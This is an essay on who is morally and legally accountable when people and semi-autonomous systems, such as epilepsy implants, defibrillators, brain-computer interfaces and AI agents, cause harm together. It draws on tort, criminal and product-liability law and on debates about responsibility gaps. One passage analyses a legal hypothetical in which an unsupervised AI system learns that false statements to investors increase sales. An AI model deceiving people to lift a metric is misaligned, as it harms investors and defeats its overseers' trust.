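# Moral and legal accountability when humans and semi-autonomous systems cause serious harm together

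## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Applied ethics, tort law and criminal law all address who is accountable when people and semi-autonomous systems cause harm together. A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that selects some of its own actions while a person sets, shares or supervises the rest. Examples include driver-assistance software, aircraft flight controls, implants that stimulate the heart or brain, and software agents that carry out long tasks. When such a system contributes to a death or serious injury that nobody intended, the user, programmers, manufacturer and regulator have often each contributed too, and each can blame another. Philosophers ask who in that group deserves blame, and their answer may differ from a court's decision about who owes money or should go to prison.

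Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, considered a brain implant for epilepsy that fails to predict and interrupt a seizure. The patient has the seizure somewhere unsafe and hurts herself or somebody else. They asked whether the patient, the programmer, the device company or the body that authorised the device would end up in court. They worried that responsibility in such cases might spread so thinly that nobody could hold any one party to account, and they concluded that people should keep oversight of the key decisions.

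### What makes a system semi-autonomous

The implant works in a closed loop. Electrodes record the patient's brain activity continuously, a computer searches the recording for signs of a coming seizure, and the device delivers an electric current to stop it. The current changes the brain activity that the electrodes record next.

An engineer can build the middle step with a fixed threshold, so that the device fires whenever activity rises above it, much as a thermostat switches on the air conditioning. Kellmeyer and colleagues see no autonomy in that, because the engineer settled every response beforehand. She can also use a learning algorithm, which draws inferences from the recordings and adapts its behaviour accordingly. They argue that such a device has at least some autonomy if the engineer can't predict its behaviour with absolute precision. The more the device adapts, the more autonomy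 they think it has.

Whether engineers can predict a system's behaviour with absolute precision is a weak test of autonomy, because ordinary software with a hidden bug also surprises its engineers, and few people would call it autonomous for that reason. The word also covers two different properties. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, distinguishes autonomy, meaning completing objectives with little or no human input, from adaptiveness, meaning learning and changing outputs over time. By these definitions, even the threshold implant is autonomous, since it fires without anyone's approval, but it is not adaptive. The distinction matters for accountability because a device that acts without approval removes somebody's chance to intervene, while a device that learns is harder to predict.

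The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, later chose a criterion close to the one from 2016. Its draft statement defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *UKJT consultation*, by the law firm CMS, the drafters used "autonomous" to mean that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control.

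How much control a user has depends on whether she is in the loop, meaning that she knows what the system is doing and can act on or stop its individual actions. Kellmeyer, in *Mind the accountability gap*, a blog post about the same research, imagines one implant with two settings. In one, the patient learns nothing about her current risk, and the device alone determines when to give a shock. In the other, a traffic-light display shows her risk as green, yellow or red, perhaps with an alarm tone, so she can climb down from a ladder or get off her bicycle. The display gives her control over her own movements but not necessarily over the shocks, so a person can be in the loop for one decision and out of it for another.

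### Four ways of answering for a harm

Asking who answers for serious harm can mean asking who is to blame, who owes the injured an explanation, who pays compensation, or whom the state punishes. These can be four different parties.

A delivery firm runs small robots that steer themselves along the pavement while an attendant watches a dozen of them on screens. One wet evening a robot swerves and breaks a pedestrian's hip. The firm's operations manager is to blame, because he had known for weeks that the robots misread kerbs in the rain and kept quiet to protect his delivery times. The manufacturer's engineers did careful work, but they owe the pedestrian an explanation, since only they can reconstruct from the logs why the robot swerved. The firm pays because employers generally pay for wrongs their staff commit at work. The court fines the attendant, who had left the screens to help a colleague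 who had fainted, because a bylaw makes leaving them an offence. The manager is never charged. The only evidence of what he knew is one employee's memory of a chat in a corridor, which satisfies the civil court but would not persuade a criminal jury.

*Moral responsibility* is being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. *Answerability* is owing those affected an explanation, whether or not one is to blame. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to undergo punishment for it. *Accountability* is broader and means having to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it, in morals or in law.

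Philosophers disagree about how distinct the kinds of responsibility are. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs three separate conceptions, adding attributability (roughly, whether an act reflects who the person is) to answerability and accountability. Smith (2012), in a reply of the same title, defended a single account. The robot case doesn't depend on which view is right, since the engineers can give an explanation that the manager can't, and the firm has money that the attendant doesn't.

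### When blame is fair

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths in any case, but she is morally responsible if she dropped the tube because she wanted them dead, and not if a fly in her eye made her stumble. The chapter also describes role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. A scientist who neglects that duty can be blamed even if she meant no harm.

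Whether blame is fair usually depends on two conditions, control and knowledge. The person must have had enough control over what she did and been aware of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out both conditions and illustrates the second with John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or if he ignored a sign above the button, because then his ignorance is his own fault.

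Philosophers disagree about how much John has to foresee. Some hold that he must have believed Mary might break her arm, or something equally specific. Others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. This disagreement matters for systems that learn. For example, a company that sells an adaptive implant knows that the implant will miss some seizures but can't know which. That ignorance may excuse the company on the first view but probably doesn't on the second.

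The control condition also has critics. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who knows that she might have a seizure, drives anyway, has one at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, yet few people would excuse her. The chapter concludes that a person can be responsible for events she can no longer control. The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that control is irrelevant, because the driver did control whether to get into the car.

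### What a claimant or a prosecutor must prove

AI systems have no legal personality, as the Law Commission points out, so any lawsuit or prosecution must be against a person or a company. Someone who sues must usually prove that their case is more likely true than not (the "balance of probabilities"), while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

*Negligence* is causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken. The defendant's actual state of mind matters much less here than in the treadmill example, because the court looks at what he should have foreseen. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI liability: no regulation, no caselaw, no problem for English law*, lists what the claimant must prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, he breached it by falling below the required standard, the breach caused the loss, and the loss was sufficiently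 foreseeable.

The Law Commission applies these requirements to a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had tested the robot thoroughly without it hurting anyone, and nobody can discover why it injured the infant. Foreseeability is the easier requirement for the family to meet. Even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be, so it is enough that a robot moving near an infant might somehow hurt the child. Breach is harder to prove, because if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they broke no duty and owe nothing. Causation can fail too, because when nobody knows what produced the harm, it is difficult to show that it would not have happened but for some act of the makers.

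*Strict liability* is liability that does not depend on fault. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she still has to prove that she suffered harm, that the thing or activity in question caused it, and that the law places the risk on the defendant. The textbook example is the keeper of a tiger, who is liable if it mauls a visitor even if the fence was well built.

*Product liability* is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. In the United Kingdom it is strict under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, so it is arguable whether an implant that everyone knew would miss some seizures is defective. American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate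 warnings. For design and warnings they often ask what a reasonable maker would have done, which makes the claim more like one in negligence. The Law Commission explains that producers are held liable partly because they are among those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Act currently covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but probably not a system that is purely software.

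Criminal law generally also requires a particular state of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person is normally guilty only if he acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the offence requires (text reproduced by the UMKC School of Law). To prove *intent*, a prosecutor typically has to show that the defendant's conscious object was to cause the result, which is rarely the case in a catastrophe that nobody wanted. To prove *recklessness*, she has to show that he was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably.

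Recklessness can be hard to prove against anyone when a system acts unsupervised. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without human review and learns that false statements increase sales. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. But no employee knew of the false statements, and the company may not have foreseen that the system would start making them. Convicting the company is harder still, because a court must generally attribute an actual person's state of mind to it.

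*Gross negligence* requires no awareness of the risk. The prosecutor must prove that a reasonable person would have seen it and that the defendant's conduct fell so far below reasonable care as to deserve punishment. In English manslaughter cases, there must also have been a serious and obvious risk of death. In the Model Penal Code, "negligently" refers to a gross departure from reasonable care, so it requires more than civil negligence does. Some traffic offences require less. To convict someone in England of causing death by careless driving, the prosecutor need only prove that the person drove carelessly and that this caused the death.

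### When nobody seems to answer

The *problem of many hands* arises when many people each contribute a little to a harm. Some of them are responsible, but it is hard to work out which ones and how much each did. In a *responsibility gap*, blame for a harm seems called for, but no one meets the conditions for being blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) traces the idea of a responsibility gap to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias.

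The legal counterpart is a liability gap, where no person or company is liable for what a system did. In its final statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found that English law can largely deal with harms caused by AI systems without a special regime, as SCL reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission is more cautious and expects gaps to be more likely where systems are highly autonomous and adaptive. It adds that many harms lead to no liability even when only humans are involved, so a gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

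## A brain implant that misses a seizure

The RNS System, made by the American company NeuroPace, closely resembles the implant that Kellmeyer and colleagues discussed in 2016. It is for people whose seizures start in one or two places in the brain, when drugs haven't worked and removing the tissue isn't an option. By early 2025 surgeons had implanted the device in more than 5,000 patients, according to *Reconstructing signal during brain stimulation with Stim-BERT*, a paper on filling gaps in its recordings.

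### How the implant senses and stimulates

A surgeon fixes a small stimulator to the skull and connects it to two leads, which usually end where the seizures start. Each lead has four electrodes that record brain activity and deliver current, as *Using vision transformers for electrographic seizure classification to aid physician review* describes.

To tell a seizure from ordinary activity, the device computes a quantity called line length over a short window of the recording:

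L = |x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|

Each x is the voltage at one instant, so L is the total distance the trace travels up and down. L is small when the trace is calm and grows with large, fast swings. When L passes a threshold chosen for the individual patient, the device treats the event as a possible seizure, according to *Dataset of chronic intracranial EEG of epilepsy patients via responsive neurostimulation system*. It can then stimulate up to five times, in pairs of bursts that typically last about a tenth of a second each. Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, put the delay around the loop at roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds. The recording goes blank during stimulation, which leaves gaps that an investigator might later want to fill.

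A low threshold catches more seizures but also triggers more unnecessary stimulation, and a high one does the reverse. Doctors adjust the settings by hand for several months after surgery, and they have to judge from the recordings which events were seizures. *Seizure Detection Devices* gives an agreement rate of 79% for these judgments, which is only moderate after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.57).

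*Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* explains that doctors originally set the implant to stop seizures from spreading, but now generally set it to respond to abnormal activity between seizures. It then stimulates often and calms the affected network over months and years. Lu and Miao report a median reduction in seizures of 82% after three years, among 324 patients. Someone who began with ten seizures a month and did as well as the median patient would still have about two. A seizure therefore doesn't prove that the implant malfunctioned.

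Other implants now work in a closed loop. Lu and Miao list one for Parkinson's disease that adjusts its current to the strength of a particular brain rhythm, and one for chronic pain that measures how the spinal cord responds to stimulation. A version for depression has so far been tried only in individual patients. Most of these controllers use thresholds or similar fixed rules, so they have little autonomy by the 2016 paper's criterion.

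### What each party knew and could do

Suppose a woman with an epilepsy implant cycles to work. The implant misses a seizure, she loses control, and her bicycle hits a pedestrian and breaks his leg. The implant works silently and gives her no information about her risk.

The patient knew that she had epilepsy and, if her doctors explained things properly, that the implant would miss some seizures, but she didn't know that one was coming. In their 2016 analysis, Kellmeyer and colleagues conclude that she has some responsibility for consenting to the implant but isn't accountable for the consequences of any particular seizure. Her consent adds little to her responsibility, though, because people receive this implant when they have few alternatives. Kellmeyer and colleagues also don't discuss her decision to get on the bicycle, which she did control. If her neurologist had told her not to cycle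 in traffic, she is in much the same position as the driver with epilepsy in the previous section, and the implant's failure to detect the seizure doesn't excuse her.

The programmer knew how the detector performed on test recordings, but he could not see this patient's brain activity that morning or intervene. He is to blame only if he did his earlier work badly, for instance by testing the detector only on people lying still in hospital beds.

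The 2016 list of possible defendants leaves out the neurologist, who set the threshold. He had months of this patient's recordings and could have lowered the threshold. If he had raised it the week before to reduce unnecessary stimulation, that decision may be the most direct human cause of the accident. But if competent doctors disagree about which recordings show a seizure, they will also disagree about the right setting, and choosing a reasonable setting isn't negligent, even if it turns out badly.

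The company knew more than any doctor about how the implant performed across thousands of patients, and it could change the software and the warnings. If reports had shown that the implant often missed seizures during exercise, the company would be at fault for keeping quiet. The pedestrian still might not be able to sue the company, because American federal law limits some claims against makers of approved devices.

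The regulator knew the trial results, including those from a blinded, randomised trial in 191 adults. It authorised the device, which would predictably miss some seizures, because it judged that the benefits outweighed that risk. It could have demanded longer follow-up, but it couldn't have done anything about a particular seizure.

Everyone in this list knew that the implant would miss some seizures, but not that this one was coming. Any blame has to rest on their earlier decisions, and it is quite possible that all of those decisions were reasonable.

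### What a warning changes

If the patient has the traffic-light display and it shows red before she sets off on her bicycle, she has a warning and a safe alternative. Kellmeyer and colleagues think that riding anyway may make her morally and legally accountable. They conclude more generally that the more a patient is in the loop, the more responsible she is for the outcome.

The 2016 conclusion doesn't fit the case that prompted it, a device that fails to predict a seizure, because the light then stays green. Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues (2021) noticed this problem in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, when they applied the analysis to criminal justice. A person who receives no warning because of a fault is no better informed than a person whose device never gives warnings, so it is hard to see why she should be more accountable. They argue that an unforeseeable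 failure should reduce her accountability if she could reasonably rely on the device. The 2016 conclusion therefore holds when the implant predicts a seizure but fails to stop it, and when the patient disregards the prediction, but not when the implant never detects the seizure.

A green light may even leave her worse off than no display, since without one she might have taken the bus. Ligthart and colleagues point out that when a brain device fails, someone who has come to depend on it can no longer predict how her own mind will behave. If the green light persuaded her to cycle, the company bears some of the responsibility, because it could have labelled the light "no seizure detected" and explained how often that would be wrong.

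If the display often gives false alarms, she is still at fault for ignoring a warning, but less so than if warnings were rare and usually right. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has two seizures a month, that the display warns her of 90% of them, and that it also gives one false warning a day. In a 30-day month she gets about 32 warnings, of which fewer than two precede a seizure, so the chance that any given warning is correct is about 6%. That is still far too high a risk to take on a busy road, so she ought to get off the bicycle every time. But most people who have stopped fifteen times for nothing will be tempted to carry on the sixteenth time, and the company can predict this when it decides how sensitive to make the display.

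A warning alone is not enough to shift blame to a patient. It must come early enough for her to act, and she must be able to notice and understand it, which she may not be able to do if the seizure impairs her awareness as it begins. She also needs a safe way to respond. A red light ten seconds before a seizure gives her time to lie down on a nearby sofa, but it is of little use if she is at the top of a ladder.

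If patients who see warnings get more of the blame, they also have a reason to choose the silent setting, which makes pedestrians less safe. Some would prefer silence anyway, since Kellmeyer and colleagues mention interviews in which patients' acceptance of a closed-loop system depended on whether it disrupted their daily routines. One solution is to hold the patient responsible for her choice of setting. The company can't avoid the problem by offering only the silent version, because withholding information a patient needs for her continuing consent undermines that consent, as Kellmeyer and colleagues argue in the same paper.

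Accountability also depends on whether the device failed to help or did harm itself. Ligthart and colleagues imagine a man convicted of child sexual abuse whose implant suppresses his sexual arousal. After four years the system malfunctions, and he touches a child. If the implant simply stopped working, he arguably returned to the self-control he had before, which may have been enough for full responsibility. If instead it stimulated his brain erratically and this caused the act, he is more like someone who suddenly develops epilepsy, and the case for excusing him is stronger. The same distinction applies to the cyclist. Her illness causes a seizure that the implant merely misses, but if faulty stimulation provoked the seizure, the pedestrian could much more easily show that the device caused his injury.

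### The argument that nobody is to blame

So far a doctor has set the threshold. Suppose instead that the implant adjusts its own. Over six months, most of its detections during exercise are false alarms, so it begins to raise the threshold whenever the patient is moving. No programmer wrote that rule and no neurologist approved it. She later has a seizure while riding her bicycle, and the implant doesn't respond.

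This is the kind of case behind Matthias's 2004 argument for a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe his reasoning and the debate that followed. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what it might do.
2. When a machine learns for itself, neither its makers nor its users have that control or knowledge over its particular actions.
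3. So none of them deserves blame for the harm that those actions cause.
4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because it isn't a moral agent.
5. So nobody deserves blame, even though the harm seems to call for it.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As Oimann and Tollon put it, he thought such a weapon would be competent enough to excuse its developers and commanders, but not enough to be blamed itself.

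The argument has a parallel in criminal law. Ligthart and colleagues describe a test that attributes one party's act to another only if the second party could control whether such acts took place and accepted them. They doubt that a prosecutor could prove foreseeability and control against either the patient or the manufacturer when the device teaches itself.

Premise 2 is mostly false for the implants in use now, because a doctor can look up the threshold and change it. The argument is about a later generation of implants, which may not be far off. *Seizure Detection Devices* already recommends deep learning as a way to improve the RNS System's detection settings and save doctors time.

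### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that the engineers chose how much freedom to build in. Kellmeyer and colleagues call this the "meta-autonomy" of design and say that it arguably leaves the burden with the engineer, however autonomous the system becomes. In the cycling case, engineers could have capped the threshold or had the implant alert the neurologist whenever it changed by more than a set amount. If such a limit was easy to add and obviously useful, they are to blame for leaving it out. But if they set sensible limits and tested them thoroughly, and the implant still found a harmful setting within them, the fact that they chose how much freedom it had does not show that they chose badly.

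*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes premise 1, using the case of the driver with epilepsy to argue that losing control doesn't necessarily excuse someone who knowingly took the risk. It also gives the example of an army officer who arms a child soldier. The officer can't control the child, but most people would hold the officer responsible if the child killed civilians. Similarly, the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner who uses a self-driving car know what sorts of accident can happen, though not when or where. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable.

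A missed seizure is a highly foreseeable accident, so this reply deals with the knowledge condition fairly well. But it works badly when applied to the user, whom the chapter treats as the most obvious culprit, because here the user is the patient. The officer who arms a child creates a danger, whereas a woman who accepts an implant reduces one she already had, so it would be perverse to blame her for deploying it. The reply fits the company better, since the company profits from selling an implant that learns. Even then, knowingly taking a risk isn't always wrong. If a surgeon warns of a 1% risk of death and operates with care, but the patient dies, we don't usually think the surgeon deserves punishment.

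Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people confuse several responsibility gaps. They separated a gap in culpability from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning people's awareness of their duties to prevent harm. These gaps need different remedies. The company can log every change in the threshold so that somebody can explain the accident to the pedestrian. A regulator can demand the same log and answer to the public for what it did with it. Engineers can learn before the launch which harms they have a duty to look for. None of this makes anyone culpable if everyone took reasonable care, so the gap that Matthias described remains even as the other three narrow.

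Someone may also owe an explanation for harm without being at fault. Maximilian Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI agents, which carry out many steps without approval of each one. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, they ask whether her instructions protected what her role required her to protect and whether she checked the agent's work often enough for the risks, rather than whether she foresaw that message. Even if she did nothing wrong, she owes an explanation of these choices because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

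The idea also applies to the implant. Someone decided what the implant could change about itself and how often a doctor would review the changes, and that person can explain those decisions to the pedestrian. Baum and colleagues say that their framework replaces the responsibility gap with an abundance of responsible parties. That is true only if the gap was a missing explanation. An explanation can tell the pedestrian why his leg is broken, but it may not give him someone who deserves his anger. Baum and colleagues also hold that people should postpone using a system they can't properly oversee. Postponing an AI secretary is somewhat inconvenient, but postponing an implant leaves people with seizures that drugs don't control.

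John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because something important is lost whatever one decides, and handing them to a machine can spare people a burden of guilt. Setting a threshold is a little like this, since it trades missed seizures against unnecessary stimulation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that we hold people responsible partly to prevent repetition and partly to affirm the victim's worth, and that both are possible without blame. For example, a programmer can correct the algorithm without being punished, and mourners can honour the dead at a funeral.

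Both points are reasonable for individuals. A neurologist who agonised over a setting doesn't need to blame himself for the accident for the rest of his life. I would be more careful about extending either point to the company, because correcting an algorithm costs money and the prospect of blame is one reason companies do it. The family also won't learn from a funeral why the implant failed.

Oimann and Tollon think the dispute has stalled because its participants disagree about the older question of what makes a person responsible. On one view, whether a person is responsible is a fact about her, such as how much control she had, and our reactions at best track that fact. On the other, which goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*, our practices of blaming and resenting make people responsible. They found that the writers who believe in a gap hold the first view,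 and found none who hold the second. If they are right, the real disagreement is about premise 1. Someone who takes the second view can say that if people come to hold implant companies responsible for what their devices learn, then the companies are responsible and there is no gap. One objection is that a practice can be mistaken, since small children wouldn't become blameworthy just because most people started blaming them. Defenders of the second view answer that blame must also be fitting, but it is hard to say when blame is fitting without mentioning control and knowledge, the conditions that produced the gap.

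So I think the argument that nobody deserves blame is correct only in a fairly small set of cases, where an implant learned something harmful even though its makers had limited and tested it sensibly and its doctors had reviewed it as often as they should.

### Movements and speech decoded from the brain

Some interfaces read the brain to carry out what the user is trying to do. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including Neuralink's N1, which has flexible threads that enter the brain; Synchron's Stentrode, which sits in a blood vessel; and Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7, which lies on the brain's surface. Software turns the recorded activity into text, a synthetic voice or the movement of a machine.

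In 2016 Kellmeyer and colleagues expected mistakes by such interfaces to be minor, such as a spilled drink or a spelling error, but thought the risks would grow as the machines became more powerful. The Wyss Center's *Who is responsible if a brain-controlled robot drops a baby?* summarises a worse case that Jens Clausen and colleagues discussed in the journal *Science* a year later. If a semi-autonomous robot has no reliable override, a person might be negligent in using it to pick up a baby, though not in using it for less risky tasks. This puts the fault in the choice of task, which the user makes calmly beforehand, so fault can be assigned without settling who moved the robot's fingers.

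Clausen and colleagues also proposed that every semi-autonomous system should have a veto, a kind of emergency stop. A veto gives the user more control and, by the reasoning of the 2016 paper, more responsibility, though how much more depends on whether she could have used it. An object falls one metre in about 450 milliseconds. Lu and Miao give delays of roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds for interfaces that detect when stroke patients intend to move, not counting the time a person needs to notice the problem. A veto could stop the robot from reaching for the baby, but it would probably come too late once the grip had opened. If the user is completely paralysed, the interface must also decode her veto from the same brain signals it has just misread.

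Decoded speech raises the problem in another form. Many speech interfaces use a language model to turn uncertain signals into fluent sentences, and Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that the model's predictions can dominate the neural evidence. The interface may then produce a sentence that the user didn't mean. If it is an insult, the harm is small, but it might be an accusation against a carer or consent to an operation. Kellmeyer and colleagues suggested giving the user final approval of the text. That makes her the author of whatever she approves, but it slows down a conversation that the technology was supposed to speed up.

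Approval is only useful if users can recognise their own words and movements, and some people with brain devices report trouble with this. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) quotes Parkinson's patients with brain stimulators who said "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll". Those devices stimulate the brain and don't decode commands, so the reports may not carry over. Systematic evidence was scarce when Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017) wrote *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, and only 11 of the 42 articles they reviewed were empirical. In one set of interviews, users tended to reject the idea that they were becoming human-machine hybrids. Researchers have since proposed asking users directly whether movements made through the device feel under their intentional control, though Richter cautions that patients and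 investigators may mean different things by a word like autonomy. Feeling that one caused a movement also doesn't prove that one did. The feeling matters for accountability mainly because a user who can't distinguish her own commands from the decoder's errors won't know when to use the veto.

Criminal law has a more basic difficulty, because a crime normally requires a physical act as well as a guilty mind. As Rainey (2024) points out in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, a totally paralysed person who operates a machine by brain activity makes no movement. The Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement. On a literal reading, a paralysed person could deliberately strangle someone with a robotic arm without committing an act. Few people would accept that result, and a court could avoid it by treating the arm as part of the person's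 body or the brain activity as the act.

Under either solution, the court must still separate what she did from what the decoder did. The Code already excludes convulsions, reflexes and any other movement that isn't "a product of the effort or determination of the actor". That test suits decoded movement rather well. The act is hers if the arm closed because she tried to close it, but not if the software misread her. Proof is harder because the best evidence of what she tried to do is a recording interpreted by the software whose accuracy is in dispute. A prosecutor might instead accuse her of failing to use the veto, but criminal law generally punishes an omission only where the person had a legal duty to act and was able to.

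Devices that change the user's own mental state raise a different problem. Rainey imagines a trial forty years from now, after a collision between two drivers who both wore devices meant to improve concentration. One driver, Smith, says his device made him unusually careful, so the accident can't be his fault. The other, Jones, says his device was influencing his brain, so he wasn't fully in control. Evidence that the device works would help both drivers, so the manufacturer is in trouble whichever one it supports. Both men chose to put the device on before driving. Rainey thinks much would then depend on how foreseeable its effects were, which would require a way to measure them that doesn't rely on the manufacturer's advertising.

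## Implanted defibrillators and the limits on suing their makers

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart continuously and delivers an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. The usual type sits under the skin below the collarbone, and an insulated wire called a lead runs from it through a vein into the heart. Kellmeyer and colleagues cited the ICD in 2016 as an existing example of the problem they expected with brain implants, because it sometimes shocks people who don't need it and the patient has no say. The Supreme Court had settled much of the question of liability in the United States in 2008, mostly in the makers' favour, but Kellmeyer and colleagues called it largely unresolved.

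### How the device classifies a heartbeat

An ICD measures the time between heartbeats. An interval of 300 milliseconds corresponds to 200 beats a minute (60,000 ÷ 300). The doctor divides fast rhythms into zones. For example, the device might treat anything above 200 as ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, and anything from 170 to 200 as possible ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers. The device reacts only after, say, 30 of the last 40 intervals have been short.

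The slower zone is difficult because a healthy heart can reach 180 beats per minute during a hard run, and a disorder of the upper chambers can drive the heart just as fast without immediate danger. To distinguish these cases from dangerous rhythms, the device checks whether the rate jumped suddenly, whether the beats are regular, and whether the electrical signal has the same shape as a stored sample of the patient's normal beat. If the rhythm still looks dangerous, the device often sends a short burst of pacing pulses. If that fails, it charges for several seconds, checks the rhythm again and delivers the shock, which a conscious patient may feel as a kick in the chest.

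Mistakes happen when a harmless rhythm passes these tests, or when a broken lead produces electrical noise that the device counts as heartbeats. This noise can trigger a long series of shocks in a person whose heart is beating normally.

Like most brain implants now in use, an ICD has little autonomy by the 2016 criterion, but it still raises the accountability problem because nobody approves the individual shock. There is good reason not to require the patient's approval, since ventricular fibrillation usually makes people unconscious within seconds, and those who most need a shock can't consent to it at the time. The LifeVest, a defibrillator worn outside the body, partly solves this by sounding an alarm first, so that a patient who is still conscious can hold down two buttons to prevent the shock. The alarm also delays treatment for everyone who needs the shock.

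Kellmeyer and colleagues reported that up to 13% of ICD patients in observational studies had received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misclassified their rhythm. They took the figure from a 2015 review of subcutaneous ICDs, a newer type whose lead lies under the skin rather than in the heart, so it may not describe ICDs in general. In PRAETORIAN, a 2020 randomised trial of 849 patients, 9.7% of those with subcutaneous devices received at least one inappropriate shock over about four years, compared with 7.3% of those with a lead in the heart. In UNTOUCHED, a 2021 study that used newer subcutaneous devices and more cautious settings, the figure was about 4% over 18 months.

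A defibrillator's settings greatly affect how often it treats patients inappropriately. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, doctors set some devices to treat only heart rates of 200 beats per minute or more, rather than the conventional 170. This reduced the risk of a first inappropriate treatment (a shock or a burst of pacing) by 79% over an average of 1.4 years, and fewer of those patients died. A wrong shock can therefore result from a threshold that a doctor chose years earlier.

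### What the Supreme Court decided

American patients were suing device makers long before the federal government reviewed devices. Pacemakers came into use around 1960, and lawsuits followed when they failed to fire, fired at the wrong time or broke, according to *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, did far more harm, causing infections, sterility and deaths. More than 200,000 claims bankrupted its maker, though most victims received only about $750 to $2,000. Injuries from unreviewed devices led Congress to pass the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to examine devices before sale.

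The strictest examination is premarket approval. *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases* (2019) explains that it requires clinical data and applies only to Class III devices, the highest risk class. ICDs are in this class. The FDA must find reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and it weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks, considering the alternatives. *Health Law* (2010) gives the example of a heart pump for children. Fewer than half the children who used it survived, but the FDA approved it because no other device had a better survival rate.

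The Amendments also contain a preemption clause, which prohibits states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The clause plainly prevents a state from setting up its own approval process for ICDs. The issue in Riegel v. Medtronic was whether it also prevents an injured patient from suing for damages under state law.

Charles Riegel had an angioplasty in 1996, a procedure in which a doctor inflates a small balloon inside a narrowed heart artery. The Medtronic catheter ruptured and caused a life-threatening heart block, according to Reinhart's *Recent Supreme Court Decision Bars Product Liability Claims*. His doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the maximum pressure on its label. Riegel and his wife, Donna, argued that Medtronic had designed, made and labelled the catheter badly. Donna continued the case after he died.

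The Court ruled for Medtronic eight to one (Goodwin, *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel*, 2009). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on a particular device, because the maker must then build it almost exactly as its application described. He reasoned that state negligence and product liability law also imposes requirements, because a jury that finds a design defective in effect demands a different one. If the jury demands more than the FDA did, the clause bars the claim. Scalia added that a jury sees the person the device injured but not the patients it helped.

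Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop states such as California from running their own approval systems, not to abolish lawsuits. Congress had acted because devices were injuring people, and the Amendments gave the injured no federal right to compensation. She argued that it would be strange for Congress to take away their existing remedy without mentioning it. She also noted that the FDA had been approving drugs before sale for decades while patients continued to sue drug companies. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with much of her account of what Congress had intended, but he voted with the majority because he thought the words of the clause covered lawsuits.

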